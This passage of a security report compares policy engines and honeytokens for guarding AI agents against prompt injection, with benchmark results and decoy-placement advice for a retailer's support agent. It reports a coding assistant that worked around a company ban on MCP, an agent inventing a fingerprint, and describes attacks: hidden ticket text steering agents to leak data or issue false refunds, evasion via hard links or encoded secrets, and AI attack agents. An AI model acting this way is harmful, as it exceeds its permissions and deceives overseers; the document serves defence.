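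*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives the language model a smaller role at run time. It applies three layers of rules. Task permissions list the tools and resources that the user's request needs. Invariants apply to every task and can, for example, forbid outgoing data transfers triggered by injected text. Obligations set conditions for doubtful cases, such as requiring approval when the source of a tool call's argument is unclear.

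The model only records facts that require reading, and it chooses from a fixed set of values, such as whether an argument came from the user or from an untrusted email. Fixed code then applies the rules. Hidden text may still cause the model to record a wrong fact, but the call must also fit the task's permissions, which ActGov derives from the user's original request.

### The same command, allowed and then refused

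These rules are fairly easy to write because they refer to typed tools, which have fixed names and labelled arguments. A refund tool has an argument called "amount", so a rule can set a limit on it. Rules for a general command shell are harder to write because each action is only a string of text, and whether that string is harmful can depend on when it is run.

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that may upload a status report to GitHub but must keep a file listing the company's servers private. The agent uploads the report, then overwrites the report file with the server list and runs the identical upload command again. The policy has to allow the first upload and refuse the second, which a rule that reads only the command cannot do.

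A policy engine could solve the problem by recording the copy. If the agent had a typed tool for copying files, the call would name the source and the destination, so the engine could mark the report as sensitive. If the agent had a shell instead, the engine would miss a copy made by a script.

Tether finds out what a command does by running it in a disposable layer on top of the real file system. It records the requests that the command makes to the operating system and holds any outgoing network traffic. From these records it infers abstract actions such as "read", "copy" and "upload", and checks them against the policy. If the policy allows everything the command did, Tether makes the file changes permanent and releases the traffic. Otherwise it discards both. The copy passes the label "Sensitive" from the server list to the report, so the second upload fails. The labels stay on the files,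 so the agent can't get around the policy by copying the list through several temporary files.

The policy engine is written in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. Sistla and colleagues proved, for example, that adding a permissive rule can't override an existing refusal. They also proved that, under their test policy, data labelled secret never enters the context of an agent whose context starts without secret data. These proofs assume that Tether has correctly inferred what each command did. When the researchers set an AI agent to attack an early version, 40% of its attempts succeeded, partly because Tether had missed hard links, which give one file several names. After two rounds of fixes, none succeeded, but there were only ten attack tasks, so other gaps may well remain.

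Christodorescu and colleagues see a similar problem with browser agents, because rules about clicks and keystrokes capture little of what an action means. The support agent needs a command line only to open attachments, so the retailer should replace the command line with a typed tool for opening them. Tether's approach is more attractive for coding agents, which can't do their job without a shell.

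None of these systems is a ready-made substitute for the refund ledger. AgentCap's budget counts calls under one token, not dollars across tickets. In FORGE, the policy author has to track timestamps by hand to set limits over time, and Tether doesn't yet count actions. Sistla and colleagues also mention Dogwood, an extension of Cedar from AWS with rules about the sequence and timing of earlier tool calls, which may be a better starting point.

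### How well the five systems did in tests

Most of the tests below use AgentDojo. AgentDyn is a harder benchmark in which agents must follow some instructions from outside content and ignore others. Agent Security Bench and InjecAgent also test whether attackers can misdirect agents that use tools. Arrows show the change from results without the system to results with it. Ranges cover several models.

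| System and benchmark | Tested by | Attack success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent, AgentDojo | Shi and colleagues | 39.9% → 1.0% | Maintained, by their account |
| Progent, Agent Security Bench | Shi and colleagues | 70.3% → 3.9% | Maintained, by their account |
| Progent, AgentDojo | Zhang and colleagues | 3.1–6.9% → 0–0.8% | 65.3–87.8% → 38.8–81.6% |
| FORGE, AgentDojo | Palumbo and colleagues | 14.1% → 0.9% | 83.7% → 62.5% |
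| ActGov, AgentDojo | Zhang and colleagues | 3.1–6.9% → 0% | 65.3–87.8% → 61.2–75.5% |
| ActGov, AgentDyn | Zhang and colleagues | 3.6–11.1% → 0.4–0.7% | 46.7–76.7% → 43.3–66.7% |
| AgentCap, AgentDojo, GPT-4o | Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao | 45.6% → 5.1% | Down 3.1 points |
| AgentCap, AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao | 33.2% → 0% | Down 7.2 points |
| AgentCap, InjecAgent | Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao | 12.0–23.2% → 0–8.6% | Down 5.9–11.7 points |
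| Tether, recorded coding runs | Sistla and colleagues | Blocked all 344 attacks | Interrupted 4.7% of harmless runs |

The results for FORGE, ActGov, AgentCap and Tether come only from the teams that built them. Other teams have tested Progent, but only to compare it with their own systems. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao found that agents using GPT-4o completed 68.0% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks under Progent and 78.4% under AgentCap. They attribute the gap to Progent's generated policies, which often allow only the argument values that the model anticipated. Zhang and colleagues found that agents using DeepSeek-v4-pro completed 81.6% of tasks under Progent and 75.5% under ActGov, but with GPT-4o mini, completion under Progent was only 38.8%. Progent depends on a model to write good policies, so it probably reduces task completion more when the model is weaker.

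The table doesn't show which system is best, because the teams tested them differently. Without any defence, 45.6% of the AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o succeeded in the AgentCap tests but only 25.2% in the FORGE tests, although both used 949 attacked cases. The FORGE row starts from 14.1% because those agents already had a simple defence that repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results. The AgentCap figures come from single runs, whereas Palumbo and colleagues averaged five.

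Most of these systems reduce how much ordinary work agents complete, and FORGE's loss of 21 percentage points on AgentDojo would be hard for a business to accept. It did much better on simulated customer service, which is closer to the retailer's case. Averaged over three models, task completion rose from 74.7% to 81.5% for an airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for a shop, probably because a refusal gave the agent a chance to correct a mistake. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did slightly worse on the airline tasks with FORGE. In similar tests by Sankar and colleagues, completion fell slightly with a check in place, even when agents received hints.

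Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs, so they could count interruptions but not finished tasks. Their perfect score covers only runs in which Tether could model every action. By their count, 28.2% of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other require judging the content, for example when an agent puts malicious code into a file it may edit. They also refined their policy by testing it on benchmark runs, so a new user would probably see a rate higher than 4.7%.

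The language model that reviews commands in Claude Code's Auto Mode caught 91.6% of the same attacks and interrupted 9.7% of the harmless runs. When it was also given Tether's rules as text, it caught 89.2% and interrupted 3.5%. The choice of runs favours Tether, however, because a language model can also attempt cases that require judgement.

Each of AgentCap's checks took less than 0.2 milliseconds, and FORGE's typical decision took less than 1 millisecond. But the average AgentDojo run grew from 5.9 to 7.7 seconds with FORGE, partly because agents kept trying after they were blocked. The Tether paper suggests replacing its method of tracing commands, which noticeably slowed the experiments. Progent makes extra model calls to update its policy, and ActGov makes them to extract facts, so both probably delay each action more than a fixed check would.

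### Who writes the rules

People can write the rules in advance. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote one policy for each AgentDojo domain from the descriptions of its tools and tasks, and froze the policies before testing. Nobody who writes a ticket can influence such a policy. But writing one is slow and error-prone. Sistla and colleagues recall that the security community took about five years to develop practical policies for SELinux, an access-control system for Linux.

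Software can find some of the errors. AgentCap's analyser found that one customer-service policy made it impossible to delete a customer, because the action's prerequisite conflicted with another rule. FORGE can also use a model to translate a written company policy into formal rules, but Palumbo and colleagues warn that the model may omit or invent a clause. They therefore check that every requirement has a rule and that every rule is based on a requirement.

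Alternatively, a model can draft the rules from each task, as in Progent. These rules fit the work more closely, but users rarely describe a task completely. By the time a user makes a follow-up request, the context may also contain hidden instructions that influence the next draft. Christodorescu and colleagues note that clearing the context first would be secure but would erase what the agent has learned. Progent keeps the context and asks for approval before adding permissions.

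ActGov learns rules from records of past work. For the main tests, GPT-5.5 proposed rules over ten rounds, using tool descriptions, harmless tasks and attacks that had got through. A solver searched for cases that broke the stated safety requirements, and people reviewed the result. With the reviewed policy, the agent completed 60.0% of AgentDyn tasks. With policies drafted from less training data and without human review, the same agent completed between 28.3% and 53.3%, depending on which model had drafted the policy.

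Learned rules work poorly on new tasks. When Zhang and colleagues applied a policy learned on AgentDojo to AgentDyn, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 10.0% of its tasks. A company's logs may also lack legitimate jobs that happen once a year, and they may contain attacks that nobody noticed. A model that mistakes such an attack for normal work could write a rule that allows it.

The support agent's job is narrow, so the retailer's staff should write the lasting limits, including the refund total and the rule on outside addresses. A model can then draft narrower permissions for each ticket. A mistake in those permissions may block useful work, but it can't let the agent exceed the staff's limits. Past tickets are most useful for testing which legitimate requests a new rule would block.

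### When a rule is wrong or missing

One objection to all five systems is that a correct engine will still enforce a bad policy. Suppose the retailer's rule checks only the "to" field of an email because its author forgot that the tool also has a "cc" field. Hidden text can then make the agent copy the attacker on a reply to the customer. The engine allows the email because it satisfies the rule, and the attacker receives the customer's data.

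Palumbo and colleagues accept this and promise only that FORGE enforces the policy it is given. The AgentCap tests show that the problem is practical. Some of the attacks that still succeeded against GPT-4o used arguments that the policy didn't protect. Others delivered a value through a field that nobody had labelled. (A further group aimed only to change the agent's written answer, which a check on tool calls can't prevent.)

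With Tether, the policy's author can state that secret data must never reach an outside host, and then try to prove that no sequence of allowed actions breaks this requirement. A failed proof may reveal a missing rule. But someone still has to think of the requirement, and the system has to represent the relevant action correctly. If the retailer's model of an email has no "cc" field, the proof will succeed even though the agent can still leak secret data by copying an outside address.

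The best reply to the objection is to keep the policy small and deny everything it doesn't allow. If the author forgets to permit something legitimate, a task gets blocked and someone will probably report it. Under a policy that allows everything by default, forgetting to forbid something causes no visible problem until an attacker finds the gap.

A small policy also limits the damage from mistakes in the rules that allow actions. Because the support agent may read only one customer's record per ticket, the forgotten "cc" field exposes that record rather than the whole customer list. An attacker who can send 200 tickets might still collect up to 200 records, or one refund from each of 200 accounts, so the retailer can add limits on the total, such as $10,000 in refunds per day across all agents. That limit holds even if an attacker gets around the other rules in a way the retailer didn't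 foresee, provided every refund passes through the ledger.

These limits are useful only while the list of permissions stays short, and blocked work creates pressure to extend it. If a policy let the agent complete only 10% of tasks, like the one moved from AgentDojo to AgentDyn, frustrated staff would soon add broad exceptions. The retailer should instead add permissions one at a time and use a solver to see exactly which new calls each change would allow.

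## Choosing and placing honeytokens

An intruder who finds a forgotten copy of the customer database doesn't go through any of the retailer's policy checks. A honeytoken in that copy can still raise an alert, because it doesn't depend on anyone having foreseen the attack.

### Where the idea comes from

Augusto Paes de Barros introduced the word "honeytokens" on a security mailing list on 21 February 2003. Defenders already used decoy computers, and he asked why a decoy couldn't be an account or a document. Spitzner (2003), in *Protocol Anomaly Detection IDS*, replied the same day that a fake payroll document, for example, could contain a unique number that monitoring tools would recognise if anyone moved the file across the network.

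Later that year, Spitzner explained the principle in an article published by Symantec (2003). A hospital adds a record for a nonexistent patient called John F. Kennedy. Hundreds of employees are allowed to open patient records, so it is hard to tell which of them are snooping, but nobody needs this record to treat anyone. Spitzner adds that opening it doesn't prove malice, because an employee may be confused.

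In *Honeywords*, Juels and Rivest (2013) applied the principle to stolen password files. Systems usually store passwords in scrambled form, but a thief who copies the file can often recover them by guessing. Juels and Rivest proposed storing 19 false passwords beside each real one and keeping the real one's position on a separate server. A thief who recovers all 20 and tries one at random has a 5% chance of getting in and a 95% chance of setting off an alarm. These odds hold only if the false passwords look as plausible as the real one. If the thief could rule out 16 of the false ones, the chance of getting in would rise to 25%.

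### How a decoy cloud key raises an alert

An AWS access key makes good bait because it might give an attacker access to a company's whole cloud account. Rapid7 (2016) published instructions for making a decoy key by hand. *Breach Detection at Scale with AWS Honey Tokens* describes an automated system that Bourke and Grzelak built at Atlassian, a software company.

The defender first creates a separate AWS user for the decoy, with a policy that denies every action on every resource. Tracebit, which sells decoys, says that granting no permissions isn't enough, because a resource elsewhere may have its own policy that gives the user access. AWS always allows one call, which returns the identity behind a key, so the user's name shouldn't reveal that the key is a decoy.

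The defender then issues a key for this user and records where it will go and who is responsible for that location, in fields Bourke and Grzelak call "Location" and "Owner". Finally, the defender writes the key to that location, such as a file on the support agent's server.

An intruder who finds the key might ask AWS for a list of storage buckets. AWS recognises the key, refuses the request and logs it. A small program reads the log, looks up the key in the defender's records and sends an alert. The alert includes the network address the request came from, the attempted action and the place where the defender planted the key. The location of the key is especially useful because it shows what the intruder has already reached.

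A made-up AWS credential in the right format wouldn't work as a honeytoken, because it belongs to no account and so no account's log would record an attempt to use it.

Thinkst, a company that sells honeypots, offers a free decoy AWS key. According to its guide, *AWS API Keys Canarytoken*, Amazon's logging may delay the key's alert by 2 to 30 minutes. The agent in the Key Vault case was taking data five minutes after its first search.

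AWS also doesn't log every call. Tracebit gives the example of a request to list message queues. Thinkst's *A “Safety Net” for AWS Canarytokens* (2022) describes a program that periodically checks AWS's record of when each key was last used and sends an alert if that time is later than the last use in the log. Tracebit thinks AWS is unlikely ever to keep a last-used record for temporary keys.

### Decoys that suit agents

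Decoy keys belong where agents and intruders look for real ones. Zeltser's *Plant Honeytokens to Detect Intrusions* suggests putting them in a spare profile in a developer's AWS credentials file, or in a backup file beside it. Build pipelines, which test and deploy software automatically, are another good place because they handle many secrets. Tracebit reports that decoy AWS keys revealed the breach of CircleCI, a company that runs such pipelines for others.

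A fake customer record can catch someone who copies a database. Bourke and Grzelak suggest a record that a query for the whole table returns but ordinary business queries never do.

A decoy can also sit in the text that the model reads. In *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026), the real credentials stay in the software that runs the tools, and the model sees only decoys. If a decoy appears in the agent's answer, the agent is leaking secrets. This would work well with the retailer's credential broker. The method doesn't cover secrets in tool calls, so the retailer would also have to search outgoing emails for decoys.

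Decoy tools appear in the agent's tool list beside the real ones. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026) gives them names such as "admin_shell" and "system_key_dump". The detector raises an alert when the agent calls one of these tools, and can also raise one when input text mentions a decoy by name. Text alerts come earlier, but a harmless document about the tool would trigger them too. Munirathinam claims that calls to decoy tools identify attacks with 100% precision, but supports this only with software tests of the detector.

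The default names are public, so an attacker can tell an agent to avoid them. *Anatomy of a tripwire*, by Decoy, a company that makes such tools, describes giving each installation 6 tools from a pool of more than 40. Decoy says a call to one of them shows which installation it came from. The alert needs an installation identifier as well as the tool's name to show this, because with a pool of 40, each tool would appear in about 15% of installations.

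An intruder may also read the configuration file that lists an agent's tool servers. Thinkst's *One for all the models out there!* (2026) describes a decoy Model Context Protocol (MCP) entry for this file. The owner can set it to alert on any connection or only on a tool call. Thinkst recommends connection alerts for companies that don't use MCP and tool-call alerts for those that do.

The company's own agents read the same file. Zeltser's *Build a Decoy MCP Server to Catch AI Agent Attackers* warns that they will connect to the decoy in every session unless someone disables the entry. Disabling it may not be enough. In an example from Thinkst, company policy had disabled MCP, but a coding assistant still read the file and contacted the decoy server with commands it wrote itself. Such an alert shows that an agent worked around a restriction, but it doesn't mean an attacker is present.

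Honeypots can catch agents too. Thinkst's *Getting Agents to tell on themselves* (September 2026) describes Agent Provocateur, a web server that offers help to any agent exploring the network. It then asks questions, such as what the agent plans to do next and which username it is running under. The owner can point agents to the server with files left on shared drives.

An agent's answers may be false. When Thinkst's service asked one agent for its machine's cryptographic fingerprint, the agent invented one. The connection itself is better evidence, since it shows that something is exploring where it shouldn't be. Thinkst also persuaded an agent to run code that gave Thinkst control of the agent's machine. A company should get legal advice before trying this on outsiders, because *Say Shibboleth* (2026) warns that compromising an attacker's machine can count as hacking back.

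### An alert on reading or on use

AWS logs nothing if an intruder copies a decoy AWS key from a file but never tries to use it. GitGuardian concedes in Help Net Security's *Product showcase* that its decoy keys detect use, not theft. An alert triggered by reading the file comes earlier, but some component has to record the read.

| Decoy | Alert on reading | Alert on use |
|---|---|---|
| AWS key in a file | Only with separate monitoring on the machine | Yes, for calls that AWS logs |
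| File in AWS storage | Yes, if the owner turns on logging of individual reads | Only if it contains another decoy |
| Customer record | Yes, if the database logs access to individual records | Yes, if the record contains a monitored email address |
| Tool in the agent's list | No, because every agent receives the list | Yes, when the agent calls the tool |
| MCP server entry | On connection, not when someone reads the file | Yes, when a client calls a tool |

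AWS doesn't log reads of individual stored files by default, so a decoy file may never raise an alert if the defender forgets to turn that logging on. Thinkst's *Introducing the AWS Infrastructure Canarytoken* (2025) describes software that creates decoy storage, databases and secrets in a customer's AWS account and sets up the logging for them.

*Honeypots for AI Agents* describes a tool called Snare that raises an alert when a program on a developer's machine loads the decoy AWS credentials. The alert avoids Amazon's delay because it comes before the program contacts AWS. But a program that reads the credentials file as plain text may not trigger the alert, because it doesn't load the credentials in the usual way.

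Alerts on file reads also produce more false alarms than alerts on login attempts, because indexers, backup jobs and coding assistants read many files without trying the passwords in them. The retailer should therefore treat a read as a reason to investigate and a login attempt as stronger evidence.

### On the path or beside it

An agent that already has a working credential has little reason to try another. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) put decoys beside a real leaked key, and the attacking agent ignored them and used the real one. When Ghifiardi replaced the leaked key with a decoy, agents usually took it. A decoy works best where an attacker has to look to make progress, so when the retailer moves a real key into the broker, it should leave a decoy in its place.

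Decoys outside an attacker's likely path take little effort to set up and can still catch malware that collects every secret on a disk. But a defender shouldn't leave a real key exposed and rely on the attacker choosing the decoy first.

Honeytokens in obvious places can cause false alarms because innocent users look there too. In one of Ghifiardi's tests, a legitimate agent used the decoy even though it already had the correct key. Tracebit recommends planting keys in the standard AWS credentials file, but not as the default profile on an engineer's machine, where ordinary commands would use them. On a finance chief's laptop, even a default profile would cause few false alarms.

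### Believable decoys

A decoy key should fit its surroundings. *PHANTOM* (Weinberg, 2026) compared decoys built from generic templates with decoys that used a company's own service names and web addresses. The generic decoys scored almost as well on format (0.84 against 0.88 out of 1) but much worse on fit with the company (0.40 against 0.71). Using real naming conventions is sensible, but the evidence is weak because the scoring program gave higher scores to company-specific names, which PHANTOM inserts by design, and no attacker or human reviewer judged the decoys.

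The retailer's move to short-lived credentials also makes a permanent decoy key harder to disguise. Tracebit notes that one permanent key among many temporary ones may look like a trap. Putting the key in a file that appears to be left over from the old system would help explain why it is there. A temporary decoy would blend in better, but it works for at most 36 hours, so software has to keep replacing it. An alert from a temporary key also shows that the theft happened within those 36 hours.

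AWS keys also reveal which account issued them. Tracebit explains that anyone can work out the account number without contacting AWS, and that some attack tools check it against the accounts of known decoy providers. A key from an otherwise empty account that the retailer owns would be harder to recognise as a decoy than one from a public decoy service.

How much disguise a decoy needs depends on the attacker. GitGuardian argues that credential-stealing malware is far less discerning than most threat models assume, citing Shai-Hulud, which searched whole disks and tested whatever it found. A language model, however, can consider whether a key makes sense where it is, and *Say Shibboleth* cites work on attack agents that skip hosts they suspect of being honeypots. The retailer should at least avoid default names and generic templates.

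### Keeping decoys in working order

Each location needs its own token. If the retailer put one key on 200 servers, an alert would show that someone had found it but not where. AWS allows 5,000 users per account and two keys per user, so one account can supply up to 10,000 permanent decoys. In 2003, Spitzner similarly proposed planting a different fake login in each executive's mailbox to show whose email an intruder was reading.

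Copies make it harder to tell where a decoy was stolen. If a nightly backup includes the decoy and an intruder steals it from there, the alert still points to the original server. The retailer should exclude decoy files from backups where it can, and otherwise record the backup as a second possible source.

Security scanners can also set off false alarms, because some test the keys they find. The retailer can set its own scanner to skip the decoys, but an attacker who read the list of exceptions would know which keys to avoid. The retailer should keep that list where neither the agent nor the build pipeline can read it. Decoy web links cause the most false alarms, according to Zeltser, because people click on them and automated tools follow them.

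The agent's legitimate instructions shouldn't mention the decoys. If a setup guide points the agent to a file that holds a decoy key, the agent may use the key in good faith. Telling the agent in its prompt never to use that key would be just as bad, because hidden text could make the agent reveal which key is the trap.

Decoys also disappear when staff rebuild machines or tidy up files. GitGuardian's software checks which laptops carry a decoy and replaces any that someone has deleted. The retailer should do the same for its servers and periodically trigger each decoy to confirm that the alert reaches someone. After a real alert, it should plant a new decoy, since the intruder may recognise the old one.

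### Four honeytokens for the support agent

The retailer can now choose decoys for the support agent:

| Honeytoken | Place | What raises the alert | Who could touch it innocently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database login | The agent's configuration file | An attempt to log in | A developer, or the agent itself if its proper access fails |
| AWS key | The pipeline that builds and deploys the agent | A call to AWS | A scanner that tests keys, or an engineer who picks the wrong one |
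| Customer record | The customer database | A query that returns it, or an email to its address | Backup jobs, reports, mass mailings, or an employee browsing records |
| Tool for exporting all customers | The agent's tool list | A call to the tool | The agent, if a customer asks for a copy of their own data |

The database login replaces the real key that the agent stole in the parcel-ticket attack. It belongs to a real database account that can't read any table, and the database log records each attempt to use it, which avoids the delay of Amazon's logging. The developer must make sure the agent program doesn't try the login when it starts. If the retailer has replaced the agent's command line with a typed tool for opening attachments, the agent should no longer be able to reach the file. An alert would then suggest that an intruder is on the server or that the restriction has failed.

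The AWS key covers an attack that never involves the support agent, such as a malicious software package that collects secrets while the pipeline builds the agent. Using a separate key for each build would show which build the key leaked from.

The fake customer record has an ordinary name, because a famous one would tempt curious employees to open it. No real customer opens tickets from that account, so the support agent never receives a token for it. The nightly backup reads every record, so the retailer has to exclude the backup program's account from the read alert, and a thief using the backup account could then read the data without raising an alert. The retailer may still notice the theft if mail arrives at the record's email address, which it has given to nobody else. The marketing team must leave that address out of its mailings.

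The decoy tool does nothing except raise an alert and return an error. AgentCore's gateway has to allow calls to the tool and pass them to a harmless decoy server, because it would hide the tool from the agent if the retailer's policy denied every call. The tool's description should say that it exports every customer's data, so that the agent is less likely to choose it when one customer asks for their own. The retailer should also run the agent on past tickets to see whether harmless requests lead it to call the tool.

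None of these alerts proves an attack, and what the retailer should cut off depends on which decoy raised the alert.

### What no honeytoken can see

Hidden text in a ticket might cause the support agent to refund $80 for a parcel that arrived on time. The agent would open the right customer's record, use the proper refund tool and stay within the refund limit. It would touch none of the four decoys, because the refund requires no other credentials and no other customer's data.

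Planting more decoys wouldn't help, because a fake order catches only someone who looks at orders that no ticket mentions, and this agent has no need to do that. Alerting on every call to the refund tool wouldn't help much either, since nearly every alert would be about an honest refund. To detect a false refund, the retailer has to compare the claim with other evidence, such as the courier's delivery record.

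## How well honeytokens catch AI agents in experiments and in use

An intruder who searches for keys may well touch a decoy, whereas someone issuing a false refund would not. Experiments with AI agents give some idea of how often intruders touch decoys, and whether a decoy protects anything or only raises an alert.

### A decoy beside a leak, and a decoy in its place

Ghifiardi built a small records service with one deliberate weakness, a debugging page that showed a real service key to anyone who opened it. That key could export all the records. The attacker was a language model that could only send web requests to this service.

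In the first study, a model with 9.7 billion parameters attacked a site whose debugging page leaked a real key. The decoys beside that leak were a backup file containing a fake key and an outdated internal interface mentioned in the site's documentation. In both sessions with decoys, the agent took the real key from the debugging page and exported the records within six requests and about a minute, without opening a decoy. The two sessions started from the same random seed and used exactly the same number of tokens, so they are closer to one observation than two. In a third session, without decoys, the agent also found the key but kept getting the export address wrong until its time ran out.

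The second study used a model with 4 billion parameters and compared three versions of the service, with 20 sessions each:

| Version | What the debugging page returned | Agent stole the records | Service identified the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak open | The real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Leak closed | A "not found" error | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Decoy in place of the leak | A fake key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

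Closing the leak brought thefts to zero, so the experiment couldn't have shown any further prevention from the decoy. The decoy did give the owner better evidence, because the owner could see someone use a stolen key and block that client before it found another weakness. Closing the leak alone shows the owner only a request for a missing page, which any curious visitor might send. In the one session that went undetected, the agent read the fake key but then presented a different, unrecognised credential.

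These results come from one artificial service with one planted weakness, and both models were small. Zero thefts in 20 sessions is compatible with a true theft rate of up to 16%. In the second study, Ghifiardi told the agent where to look and where to export the records, so the 19 out of 20 measures how often an agent uses a key it can hardly miss. In a company's network, the agent would first have to find the decoy.

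### Whether decoys can prevent harm as well

A decoy can do more if its alert also redirects the attacker's requests. Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) tested such a honeypot in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*. Before any attack, two agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 prepare the defence. One reads a web application's source code and lists up to ten places an attacker is likely to attack. The other designs fake pages and endpoints (addresses that accept requests), hints that lead to them, and fake credentials. When a visitor touches one of these decoys or sends attack code to a predicted place, a router sends all that visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application.

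The attackers were Opus 4.8 itself and ARTEX, the framework used in the autumn's intrusions, which ran on the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In each task, the attacker had to find a known vulnerability in a web application on its own. The control was the same application with no defence.

| Attacker and tasks | Real application compromised, no defence | Real application compromised, honeypot | Attack worked only on the copy |
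|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, 40 tasks | 26 | 5 | Not recorded |
| ARTEX, the same 40 tasks | 20 | 0 | 14 |
| ARTEX, 20 new tasks | 15 | 0 | 12 |

Nine of the 40 tasks in the second row have no valid run with the honeypot, so the zero covers 31 tasks. The first row somewhat overstates how well the defence works, because Roh and colleagues developed the honeypot on those tasks with that attacker. The third row is the fairest test because they designed nothing around those applications.

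The last column shows that ARTEX still found and exploited vulnerabilities in many of the applications, but every successful attack hit the copy, which held nothing of value. The defence depends on diverting the attacker early. The router did so after a median of six requests and 27 seconds on the first set of tasks, and five requests and 20 seconds on the second.

Decoys explain only part of this result. In 28 of the 51 valid ARTEX runs, the router identified the attacker because ARTEX sent attack code to a predicted place, which is ordinary attack detection. In the other 23, it did so because ARTEX opened a fake page or endpoint. The use of a fake credential was never what first revealed the attacker.

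Roh and colleagues also didn't test a router that identifies the same visitors and refuses their requests, which is the comparison that made Ghifiardi's second study informative. Such a router might have protected the real applications equally well. Diversion is, however, a cheap way to keep an attacker busy. On the new tasks, ARTEX's traffic continued for a median of about 25 minutes after the router had identified it, nearly its whole time budget, and planning the decoys cost between $2.00 and $2.40 per application. A more elaborate version, in which a model invented new decoys during the attack, brought no clear improvement.

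Results vary widely when attackers can still reach the real target. Roh and colleagues describe two systems from 2026 that leave it reachable. AgentTrap places fake endpoints beside the vulnerable one, and attackers' success rate fell only from 95.8% to 79.2%. AgentSnare builds an entire decoy machine during the attack, and no attacker exploited the real target on 15 tasks. The AgentTrap result agrees with Ghifiardi's first study, in which decoys beside the path gave no protection. A decoy that absorbs the attacker enough can apparently do better, at least on a small set of tasks.

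An earlier paper, *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025), describes 15 techniques that exploit weaknesses of language models, such as their biases and limited memory. Some hide real assets, some are honeytokens that expose an agent, and some trap it in a loop. Their tool, CHeaT, inserts these into a network automatically, and they report that it protected all 11 practice machines they tried. The machines came from capture-the-flag contests, where players break into deliberately vulnerable computers. Because the result covers the whole collection of techniques, it doesn't show how much of the protection came from honeytokens. It is also easier to place a trap where an agent will meet it on a practice machine than in a company's much larger network.

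A different sort of decoy had the largest preventive effect. Tracebit puts text inside a fake secret to disrupt any agent that reads it, and calls this a context bomb. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, a single context bomb reduced the share of runs in which agents gained administrator access from 57% to 5%, and the share that ended in complete compromise from 36% to 1%. Opus 4.8 gained administrator access in 93% of runs without the text and in none with it.

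Those numbers come from the company that sells the decoys. They also measure how current models react to a particular text, and an attacker can change models. Ghifiardi left such text out of the decoys so that the defence wouldn't depend on how one model responds to a prompt. *Say Shibboleth* cites evidence that developers increasingly train models to resist injected instructions, which could also make such text less effective. A retailer might reasonably add it to a decoy secret, but should still fix any real weakness.

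### Decoys that reveal a hijacked agent

All of these attackers came from outside. The retailer also wants to know when hidden text in a ticket has taken over its own support agent, and two experiments tested decoys for that purpose.

In *AgentShield*, Rassul and Rashid (2026) monitored an agent with three kinds of check. They added three fake tools to its tool list, with names such as "exfiltrate_data_to_attacker_server" that no honest task would call for. They also planted five fake credentials in its environment and searched every outgoing tool call for them. The third check, a policy rule rather than a decoy, flagged any tool call with a value that wasn't on a list of approved values, such as known bank accounts.

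Rassul and Rashid ran 512 attacks on each of four models on the AgentDojo benchmark. They report that AgentShield detected 117 of the 129 attacks that succeeded against GPT-4o-mini and all 125 that succeeded against GPT-5-mini. Most of the detection came from the policy rule, a list of approved values, which fired 458 times across the 2,048 runs. The models called the fake tools only 82 times. GPT-5-mini made 59 of those calls, and Llama 3.3 made none.

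The fake credentials caught nothing in the standard tests because the agents worked through tools and never browsed the files where the credentials were stored. They were triggered in separate attacks aimed at stealing credentials.

The headline detection rates are also uncertain. If 129 and 125 of 512 attacks succeeded, the success rates were about 25% and 24%, but elsewhere Rassul and Rashid report undefended success rates of 10.0% for GPT-4o-mini and zero for GPT-5-mini. They may have counted success in two different ways, but the detection rates are shares of successful attacks, so they depend on which count is used.

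For decoys in the text that the model reads, Chauhan and Revankar give a simple formula in *Caught in the Act(ivation)* for the chance of detecting a leak. Suppose the model can see m real credentials and k decoys, and an attack makes it reveal one of them at random. If the detector misses a share β of the decoys that leak, then:

chance of detection = k / (m + k) × (1 − β)

If an agent picks at random from one real key and four decoys, a perfect detector has a 4/5, or 80%, chance of catching it. Raising that to 95% takes 19 decoys, the number Juels and Rivest proposed storing beside each real password. Hiding the real key from the model improves detection more than adding decoys does. In the honeytoken design for agents, the real key stays in the software that runs the tools, so any key the model picks is a decoy, and one decoy is enough for a 100% chance.

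Chauhan and Revankar warn that the assumption of a random choice fails if anything in the text shows which key is real. The detector is also a weak point. It caught every leaked decoy without a false alarm on a small set of scenarios, but a hijacked agent may encode a secret before sending it, and a search for the exact text would miss it. On a wider set of prompts, some with encoded output, a plain text search scored only 0.51 on a measure that combines missed leaks with false alarms, where 1 is perfect.

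To get around this, Chauhan and Revankar also trained a detector on the model's internal activity, which can flag an attempt before the model writes anything. It scored 0.99, with false alarms on 1.5% of harmless prompts. Only a company that runs the model itself can use the detector, because providers of closed models don't expose this activity. Chauhan and Revankar call all these results preliminary.

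### Whether capable agents see through decoys

Supporters of decoys argue that an agent will try whatever looks useful, because trying takes almost no effort. Critics expect that more capable agents will recognise a decoy and leave it alone.

The most extensive comparison so far favours the supporters. Prinos, Brush and Denton (2026) tested 21 models at Horizon3.ai, a security company, and summarise the tests in *Hacking the Hackers*. Each model received 174 snapshots of computer systems, such as file listings and server logs, and marked the lines it would attack and the lines that looked like traps. An earlier study had asked 47 professional security testers the same questions.

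| | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Marked a trap for attack | 78.5% | 37% |
| Marked a real weakness for attack | 77.6% | 44% |
| Effect of a nearby decoy on attacks against real weaknesses | No significant change | 22% fewer |

Recognising a trap did little to stop the models from attacking it. When a model's written reasoning identified something as a trap, the model still marked it for attack 73% of the time and avoided it 20% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 identified far more of the traps than Llama 4 Maverick (98% against 10%) but attacked a similar share (73% against 68%).

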